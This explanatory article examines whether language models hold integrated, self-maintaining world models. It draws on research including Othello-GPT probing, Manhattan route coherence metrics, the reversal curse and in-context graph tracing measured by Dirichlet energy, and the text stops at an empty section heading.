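# Do AI systems have integrated, self-maintaining world models? Stored structure, in-context learning and the idea of transient self-organisation

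## What an integrated, self-maintaining world model would be

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its output depends on two kinds of structure. The first is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and stay the same for every user and conversation until the model is trained again. The second forms while the model reads a prompt and does not carry over to a new conversation. Researchers disagree about whether either amounts to a world model, meaning an internal representation of the process that produced the data, such as the board position behind a written list of chess moves.

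A person's picture of the world is mostly consistent, persists through sleep and changes when part of it turns out to be wrong. Whether anything inside a language model does the same depends on how these systems process text and on what "integrated" and "self-maintaining" are taken to mean.

### How a transformer reads and writes

Most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and later models kept its main parts while growing far larger. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, brings in information about the token's place in the sequence, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest of Meta's models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*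 (2024) has about eight billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what was there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

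$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One such run through all the layers is a forward pass. The vectors that arise along the way are the model's activations.

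Attention matters most for structure that comes from a prompt, because it is the only place where one token can influence another. At each position the model multiplies the current vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others and uses the results to mix the values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation for all positions at once:

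$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a range where training still works. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If a query scores 2 against one key and 0 against another, the position receives a blend of about 0.88 of the first value and 0.12 of the second. A layer runs many such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrix for the queries. The small Llama model has 32 heads in every layer.

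A model that learns to predict the next token must not see it in advance, so the design includes a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero. The vector at a given position therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point. Only the last position has access to the whole context (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026), and the model predicts the next token from there. The mask also prevents later text from changing earlier vectors. If the tenth sentence of a prompt contradicts the first, the vectors at the first sentence stay unchanged, and any correction has to appear at later positions.

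Because earlier positions never change, the model need not recompute them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows from the attention sum that attention for the newest token requires the keys and values of every earlier token but not their queries, so software can store the keys and values and reuse them. In the small Llama model, the store grows by 65,536 numbers per token (32 layers, each with eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers). These numbers derive from the context and stay separate from the learned weights, a distinction that *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) draws explicitly. Some services keep the store for a while and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. This saves computation but is not learning, because the same text would have produced the same keys and values.

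A language model generates text in a loop. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, software picks a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) notes that generating each new token requires the full set of weights. Only the text and the stored keys and values carry over from one step of this loop to the next, and anyone with the text and the weights could recompute the keys and values.

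### What a prompt changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose a model receives this prompt:

*cat → chat, dog → chien, house →*

A capable model continues with "maison". If the prompt is instead *cat → cats, dog → dogs, house →*, the same model continues with "houses". Neither prompt includes an instruction to translate or to form plurals. This ability to do a new task from examples or observations in the context, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented the model GPT-3, made it widely known. Its experiments typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt and did not update the weights.

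The model processes both prompts with the same weights, including the matrices that compute queries, keys and values. It also looks up the same vectors for "house" and for the arrow. The activations at the opening "cat →" are identical too, because the causal mask hides everything that follows. The runs first diverge at "chat" and "cats". From there on, the keys and values differ, and later positions draw on them in different proportions. This changes the vector at the final arrow and therefore the prediction, a difference that disappears if the examples are removed.

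In an experiment in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, translated English words into French with 4% accuracy without examples and 88% with them. The researchers then took the activation at the last arrow of a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run without any, which raised accuracy to 78%. This single vector therefore provided most of the accuracy gained from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that such vectors also appear in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, but that how they form and encode a task remains poorly understood.

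A vector that represents "translate into French" is far from a world model, though. It selects a procedure, and much of the knowledge that the procedure uses was already in the weights. Prompts that describe something new, such as the layout of an invented map, are more informative because the relations between the parts appear only in the context. Internal structure that reflects such relations is an in-context representation.

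### What counts as a world model

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition of "world model". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a world model usually predicts how the environment will change and what reward will follow, so that the system can plan. Other researchers use the term for programs that generate realistic video without representing actions.

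For structure inside a trained network, the most careful proposal comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They illustrate it with a hypothetical network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $w$ is the actual living room. A camera turns it into input data, $\alpha(w)$, and the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations. The candidate world model is something much simpler than the room: the robot's place on a floor plan, $\varphi_1(w)$. The network contains this world model if a simple function $g$ recovers the place on the floor plan from the activations:

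$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

The function $g$ must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could work out the robot's position from the raw camera image by itself, and we would learn little about the network from its success. Researchers therefore use a probe, a simple classifier (often a linear one) that they train to read a property out of the activations.

Recovery is only half of the test. A network may hold information that plays no part in what it does, and with thousands of dimensions to search, a probe will often find something. So Li and colleagues add a causal condition. Let $f_2$ be the rest of the network and $h$ a function that picks out the aspect of the output one cares about, such as the direction in which the robot moves. The floor plan must then suffice to determine that aspect:

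$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

for activations $z$ and some function $\varphi_2$ from places to directions. The practical check is an intervention: change or erase the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the text turned positive.

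A lookup table is an example of what the test is meant to exclude. A program could list every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe and store the resulting board beside each. It would never make a mistake, but no part of it would represent the position itself. Two sequences that lead to the same board would have unrelated entries, and changing one would leave the other as it was. Li and colleagues conclude that perfect accuracy does not establish a world model, and they look at a system's internals instead of its score. Their reason is partly practical, since much of the dispute is about whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike those tested.

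They also guard against trivial positives. If an equally simple function could read the property directly from the input, finding it in the network is not evidence that the network learned anything. Tables of word co-occurrence already contain a rough linear map of social and geographical facts, so finding such a map in a language model's activations is weaker evidence than it seems. Likewise, if the required output already contains the property, the task almost forces the network to represent it.

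The definition is modest in other ways. It requires a representation of the current state of the world, but not the ability to simulate what an action would do. The representation can be approximate, so a network may rely partly on a world model and partly on crude shortcuts. A world model can also be "local", meaning that it works for some inputs but doesn't apply to others. Li and colleagues speculate that local models may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

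*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-part test to structure that a model builds from a prompt. It compares erasing the relevant part of the activations with erasing a random part of the same size, because any damage may spoil a prediction. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "inert" for structure that passes the first half of the test but fails the second, meaning that a probe can read it out but the model does not use it for the task at hand.

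### Integrated and self-maintaining

The phrase "integrated, self-maintaining world-model" comes from Vieira and Gabora's *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (AAAI Symposium Series, May 2026). They argue that mainstream methods, which reduce prediction errors or maximise rewards, do not explain how an AI system could come to have such a model, which they say is widely regarded as central to consciousness. In their view, present systems show only limited organisation of the required kind, and it is tied to a task and lost when the context changes. They suggest that in-context learning may be a brief instance of it, in which the prompt sets off a network of representations that help to produce and sustain one another until a new prompt dissolves the network.

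One can examine the claim about organisation without settling anything about consciousness. But "integrated and self-maintaining" covers at least five distinct properties, and a system could have some without the others.

Integration means that what a system learns in one context is available in others. Someone who has learned a town by driving through it can usually guess how long a walk to the station will take, or tell a visitor which hotel is closer to the river. A system that could only repeat the driving directions would lack integration. Vieira and Gabora call representations integrated when they are mutually accessible and can trigger further mental operations without outside cues. The second condition is about what starts the activity, and a system might connect its knowledge thoroughly and still do nothing until asked.

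Coherence, in the ordinary sense, is the absence of contradiction. If a system says in separate answers that Ann is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl and that Carl is older than Ann, its answers do not reflect a single ordering of the three. Coherence does not require truth, since a novelist's map of an imaginary country can be consistent. Vieira and Gabora instead use the word for the degree to which representations keep sustaining one another over time, and they explicitly set logical consistency aside. Evidence about contradictions therefore does not directly confirm or refute their claim, but it is highly relevant to whether a model has one picture of the world or many fragments.

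For a language model, persistence means that structure outlasts the context in which it arose. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the model can take it into account for the rest of the conversation, but the information is absent from a new conversation unless a program outside the model has saved it and adds it to the text. The weights do persist, but they hold what the model learned in training, which did not include this user's allergy.

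Self-repair is more demanding, since the system has to detect damage or conflict and then mend it. Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, compare a wound with a challenge to someone's beliefs. An injured body produces platelets to stop the bleeding and white blood cells to fight infection. A person who runs into an inconsistency in their view of the world tries to resolve it by thinking it through. If a woman finds her car keys missing from the drawer where she remembers leaving them, she may conclude that her son has the car, and then that he will be late for dinner. Nobody has to point out the conflict or tell her which other beliefs it affects. When a user corrects a chatbot and it gives a better answer, the user has detected the error, so the exchange shows at most that the chatbot can mend a conflict once someone points it out.

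Self-driven activity continues without outside prompting. A mathematician on a walk, for example, may return to an unsolved problem without being asked and come home with a new question. Gabora and Bach wrote in 2024 that AI systems only respond to prompts, so they classed them as tools. The generation loop blurs this contrast slightly, because after the first token the model works partly on its own output, sometimes for thousands of tokens. But a person or another program still supplied the prompt, and the software running the loop controls when it ends. For Gabora and Bach, a structure is transient if it exists only while something outside keeps triggering it. It no longer needs that stimulus once its own products can trigger it instead.

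## World models stored in the weights

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next in a text becomes slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether what the model learns from one document is consistent with what it learns from another. The model may still learn a consistent picture, since a correct street map predicts routes using less stored information than a long list of special cases. But a long enough list can also predict the routes, and two models with equal scores can rely on quite different mechanisms.

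The weights contain a procedure for computing things like a board position or a driver's location from incoming text, but not the position or location itself. Researchers therefore look for a stored world model in the activations that the procedure produces. Most use small, closed worlds whose true state they know at every step. The model has to learn the rules of such a world in training, whereas an invented map may appear only in a prompt.

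### Reading a board out of Othello-GPT

Much of this research follows a method from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), now a historical case. The study used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip enemy discs trapped between their own. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves, wrote each as a list of squares, and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The lists did not include the rules or the state of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened on the square C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained the network again.

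The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong on activations from the network's seventh layer. Since a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computing itself, the researchers also tried it on a network with random weights, where it got about 26% wrong. Othello-GPT's training therefore accounts only for the rise from about 74% to about 98% of squares read correctly.

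To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board to choose its moves, the researchers altered it in the middle of a forward pass. Suppose the square E6 holds a white disc. They adjusted the activation vector $x$ at the last move until the probe read E6 as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise draw on unedited activations and partly restore the old position. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. For positions that legal play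 cannot produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. No list of games includes such positions, so a lookup table could not have supplied the right moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT uses a simpler code than it had seemed to: it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for black and white had read only about 75% of squares correctly, because the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" read more than 99% correctly. Editing a square in the network's representation took a single vector addition in each layer and left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu reported the same code in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple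 Transformers* (2023). Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that links internal features to the board without supervision.

Even here, the board representation only partly explains the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the full board and the legal moves first became readable. If the network always computed the board and then the moves, the board would become readable first. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often became readable earlier. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the board representation in late positions, the predictions still changed to match,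 with only 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves, only some of which use the board representation.

### Places, dates and directions

In the best-known result outside games, Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models' activations for the names of places, people and works, and recovered approximate coordinates and dates. Tables of word co-occurrence already encode some geography, so the finding is stronger evidence that the models contain this information than that they organise their knowledge around a map.

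Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific structure. If a model represents space as people do, its direction for "below" should be opposite to "above", "left" should be at a right angle to both, and adding "above" and "left" should give "diagonally above and to the left". They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each description states it.

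In a three-dimensional subspace that the researchers extracted from the activations of layer 24, the sum of two basic directions lay on average about 6 degrees from the corresponding diagonal, compared with 67 degrees in the full activation space. The regular arrangement therefore exists, but it is a small part of what these vectors encode. A search for the three most important dimensions among so few relations will also tend to bring out whatever order they have. The researchers then added direction vectors to the activations to steer the output towards a chosen relation, and concluded that the model uses the subspace in its predictions. Their definition covers only where objects are, not distance or rotation.

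### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that the usual tests are too easy. They imagined a variant of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. It would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of whether its next move is legal. The difference between two positions may show only many moves later, when a column is full in one but not in the other.

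In their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took start and end points from real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. The first model produced the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time.

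The stricter test looks at whole continuations. In this setting, a state is a pair of places, the current intersection and the destination. The model accepts a continuation after a route if it gives every step a probability above 1%. Take two routes, each leading to a state. Let $D_{\text{map}}$ be the set of continuations that the real map allows from the first state but not from the second, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. The boundary of each set, $B_{\text{map}}$ or $B_{\text{model}}$, contains only those continuations in which the difference first shows at the last step. Two fractions compare the map with the model:

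$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{map}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{map}}|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{map}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between two states that the model registers, and precision is the share of the differences it registers that are real. To measure sequence distinction, the researchers sample routes to different states and compute both recall and precision. To measure sequence compression, they sample two routes to the same state. Because the state is the same, the model should accept the same continuations after both routes, and it scores 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

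| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations per pair of routes and a single mismatch gave the pair a zero. A step with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would count as a mismatch, although the results held up under other thresholds and acceptance rules. A score of 0.10 therefore means that the route to an intersection usually affects which next steps the model accepts, which would not happen if the model followed a map. It does not mean that the model gets nine intersections in ten wrong.

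This had practical consequences when the researchers forced detours. At each step, with a probability of 1%, they replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the model trained on shortest routes, this cut the share of trips that reached the destination by a valid route from 99% to 66%. Raising the probability to 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, and still completed 97% of trips when randomly chosen legal turns replaced half of its own.

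The researchers also drew the map implied by that more robust model. They kept the intersections in place and added a false street only where a generated route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with artificial errors inserted at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes do not explain these streets.

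The same metrics help explain why the Othello results are so clean. The network trained on 20 million random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A second network, which the Othello researchers trained on about 112,000 games from human tournaments, scored 0.00 for compression. When each move had a 10% chance of a random detour, the first network completed 97% of games legally and the second 5%. The two had seemed similar under the older tests. Random play covers the whole board, including positions no expert would enter, so it tests many rules that expert play does not. The well-known evidence for a coherent world model therefore comes from a network trained on unusually thorough data. Text written by people is more like the tournament games, because writers describe what interests them and skip most of the alternatives.

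Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models reason much better. But higher scores on other tests don't establish that newer models are coherent, because GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle and was still inconsistent.

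### Good orbits, bad gravity

A world model should also help with new tasks. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also explain tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's laws. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained the transformer, which had 109 million weights, to predict the next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out data.

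They then trained the network a little further on a related quantity, the force on each planet. In Newtonian mechanics force follows from the masses and the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A network that already tracked masses and distances would need few examples to learn this. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. On one sample of solar systems, the best match was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. The same program recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

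The general version of this test is the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data leave several open. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, train the model briefly on each, and look at how it fills in the rest. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the true state behind an input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the model's answer after training on a small dataset $D$. For yes-or-no tasks the probe measures

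$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j) \mid \varphi(x_i)=\varphi(x_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j) \mid \varphi(x_i)\neq\varphi(x_j)\big]$$

R-IB is high if a model gives the same answer to inputs with the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers across the tasks to inputs with different states. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. For a token that moves along a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training improved neither score.

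This result can be reconciled with the Othello-GPT experiments, in which the board was readable and edits to it changed the moves, because the experiments test different uses of the board. Othello-GPT uses its board to choose legal moves, while the inductive-bias probe tests whether a network uses the board when it has to learn something else, such as a yes-or-no label for each position. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "flexibly deployable" if it plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Othello boards appear to be deployable only in their original context. Alternatively, the brief extra training may explain the result, since it changes the weights and may find a shortcut that bypasses a good board. Even then, the stored model would be of limited value for new tasks.

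### Many local rules

The Othello networks may generalise from the set of legal moves rather than from the true state of the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to treat different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. When they trained a network to draw the whole board, it often misplaced discs but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Training on the next move had rewarded only enough detail about the board to determine which moves were legal.

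Other researchers have looked for the rules themselves. Vafa and colleagues report that jylin04 and colleagues (2024), studying an Othello network, and Nikankin and colleagues (2024), studying models doing mathematics, both found computations that amounted to "bags of heuristics", or collections of local rules of thumb. In Othello, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in a line hold enemy discs with a friendly one behind them, those two discs flip. A network could combine hundreds of such rules without representing the general principle behind them.

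Rules of thumb and a world model can coexist. Many local rules may together represent the board correctly, and the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allows a network to arrive at a representation in any way, as long as later steps depend on it. Problems arise in cases the rules don't cover. The orbit network predicted positions very accurately but had no common law linking one set of solar systems to the next, so nothing ensured that its answers about force would agree.

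### Facts that run in one direction

Integration can fail even for a single fact. Anyone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also name her famous son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that language models often can't make this kind of reversal. The researchers trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a name followed by an achievement. The models could complete these facts in the order they were trained on, but when asked about B, they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

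Next-token training accounts for much of this. Training on a sentence that runs from A to B makes B more probable after A, but not A more probable after B, and the causal mask keeps the vectors at A from drawing on B. The model learns to recall A from B only if other text mentions them in that order. The models could reverse a fact in their prompt, so they do not lack the logic. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, again found that models could fail on simple reversals of facts learned through extra training, and generally drew such inferences more flexibly when the same information was in the context.

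Questions about celebrities are a poor test of the models of 2026. Web pages often give famous pairs in both orders, and a model that writes out its reasoning can list candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. The model may therefore reach the right answer by reasoning during generation, even if its weights store the link in only one direction. New facts that appear in training in only one order are a better test.

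Models do combine some of what they learn. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Treutlein and colleagues (2024) in which language models inferred a hidden fact from information scattered across their training data and applied it to other tasks. Whether a model connects pieces of information seems to depend on which inferences happened to help it predict the training text.

### Training for better world models

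A different training target might help if next-token prediction rewards too little structure. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Manhattan routes and trains transformers to predict several future turns at once. This gives routes that lead to the same future more similar internal states, as a map would. It can also strengthen steps that never occurred in training. In a five-state example, the training data contain the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which is not in the data. On random graphs, the probability of such illegal shortcuts rose from 0.000027 to 0.000104 as the prediction horizon grew from one token to four.

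Their remedy adds a penalty when the state predicted for a future step differs from the one the network reaches by following the real route. On the Manhattan benchmark, the best version, with a horizon of eight turns, raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of trips that still succeeded with 1% random detours from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Predicting eight turns without the penalty left compression at 0.114, a change within the margin of error. Longer horizons have so far helped only slightly, and the networks still fail in most cases to recognise that two routes have reached the same place.

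Training the network to predict the state has a larger effect. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes of two sizes. Some learned only from optimal solutions. Others also had to predict the colour of every square after each move, either before learning the solutions or at the same time. Linear probes recovered the state of the cube more accurately from this second group. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the cube with that of a different cube, the second group also more often chose a correct next move for the replacement.

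The networks were then trained with reinforcement learning. Each one attempted the same cube several times and received a reward for attempts that solved it. Those with state training gained more, especially on hard cubes. Across 41 versions with different amounts of state training, the correlation between probe accuracy and later improvement was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one. Without the weakest group of models, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that the weakest models either solved too few cubes to earn rewards or had so much room to improve that any gain looked large. That is plausible, but the figures for all 41 models are safer to rely on. More state training also means more training overall, which could separately improve probe accuracy and the ability to solve cubes.

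For a fixed amount of data, the best results in long training runs came from using only about an eighth of it for state prediction. But someone has to supply the true state, which is easy for a cube and hard for the subject matter of ordinary text. A transformer can thus learn a coherent stored model, but ordinary training often fails to produce one.

### Scores for integration, coherence and persistence

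Stored structure shows low to moderate integration. Networks use it reliably for the kind of prediction that shaped it, but much less reliably for related tasks or for recalling a fact in the reverse direction. Large language models may do better than the small networks used in most of these experiments, because their training text covers many subjects from several angles. Their difficulty in reversing facts suggests that this breadth helps only where the text also states the fact in the other direction.

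Coherence varies so much between domains that a single score would mislead. It is close to complete for a board game learned from millions of random games and poor for a city learned from efficient routes. It is unknown for the general knowledge of a current frontier model, because the strict tests require a full list of states and legal moves, which nobody has for history or medicine. The local models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected in general-purpose systems fit this evidence better than a single world model or correlations alone.

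World models stored in the weights are highly persistent because the weights outlast every conversation, but their errors persist too. When a blocked road exposes an error in a model's street map, the next conversation still starts with the same faulty map.

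## How a prompt reorganises a model's representations

Researchers can test whether a model builds a map from a prompt alone by describing a small invented world in ordinary words and checking whether the activations for those words take on that world's layout. Most later studies use a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

### Tracing a hidden graph

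The researchers placed 16 familiar words at random on a grid:

```
top row:     apple   bird   car     egg
second row:  house   milk   plane   opera
third row:   box     sand   sun     mango
bottom row:  rock    math   code    phone
```

A program started at one word on a grid and moved repeatedly to a randomly chosen neighbour (up, down, left or right), writing down each word it reached: *apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera* and so on. Llama-3.1-8B, the small Llama model, was given only this list, with no mention of a grid, and the words' usual meanings gave no clue to their places on it. The task is to continue the list with a neighbour of the latest word. It is called in-context graph tracing, where a graph is a set of points, some of them linked. The researchers also used a ring and a hexagonal lattice, which looks like a honeycomb. For the ring, the prompt was a series of random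 neighbouring pairs instead of one continuous walk.

Each occurrence of "apple" has its own activation vector. In each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens, which gave them 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to plot each word as a point, with the first two principal components as its coordinates. The first component is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first.

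In plots for layer 26 of 32, the grid takes shape as the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens. For the ring, "apple" and "orange" are close together in layer 6, where their ordinary meanings still influence the representations, but almost opposite each other around layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. Four other models from the Llama and Gemma families gave similar results.

The reorganisation is a difference between the model's vectors for early and late occurrences of the same word, which arises because later occurrences have more of the walk before them. "Reorganise" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the causal mask keeps the vector at an early "apple" fixed as the prompt grows.

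### Dirichlet energy

A plot can flatter the data, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the vectors fit the graph. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E_{\mathcal{G}}(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if not. Low energy means neighbours have similar vectors.

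Suppose four words lie on a line in the order apple, car, bird, water, and each is represented by a single number. If the numbers are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the squared differences between neighbours are 9, 4 and 1, which total 14. (The formula counts each link twice and would give 28, which doesn't affect comparisons.) The squared differences over all six pairs total 20, so neighbours account for 70%. If the numbers change to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the total for all pairs is still 20, but neighbours contribute only 3, or 15%. The representations are now ordered like the line, but they are no closer together overall.

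The comparison with all pairs matters because energy can also fall without the order improving. Halving every number cuts the energy from 14 to 3.5, and giving all four words the same number cuts it to zero. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements after rescaling the vectors to a standard spread. The pattern was similar but noisier, especially for rings.

Energy also helps explain why the plots look so much like the graphs. An assignment of one number to each point is smooth if neighbours get similar numbers. Apart from the trivial assignment that gives every point the same number, the two smoothest often produce a recognisable drawing of the graph when used as horizontal and vertical coordinates. Park and colleagues proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy while still varying in several directions, its first two principal components are exactly these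 coordinates. In Llama, the match was close for the grid (cosine similarities of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and the ring (0.94 and 0.93), but weaker for the hexagonal lattice (about 0.75).

Two components out of thousands can still be unrepresentative of the rest. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with a 16-word ring and divided the energy by the overall spread of the vectors. By 1,400 tokens the ring was clearly visible in the plot, yet this relative energy had gone from 0.785 at a short context to 0.828, a rise within the variation between runs. Vectors unrelated to the ring would score about 1.07. The words formed a ring in the most prominent directions, but the activations as a whole fitted it only a little better than chance.

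### What happens as the walk gets longer

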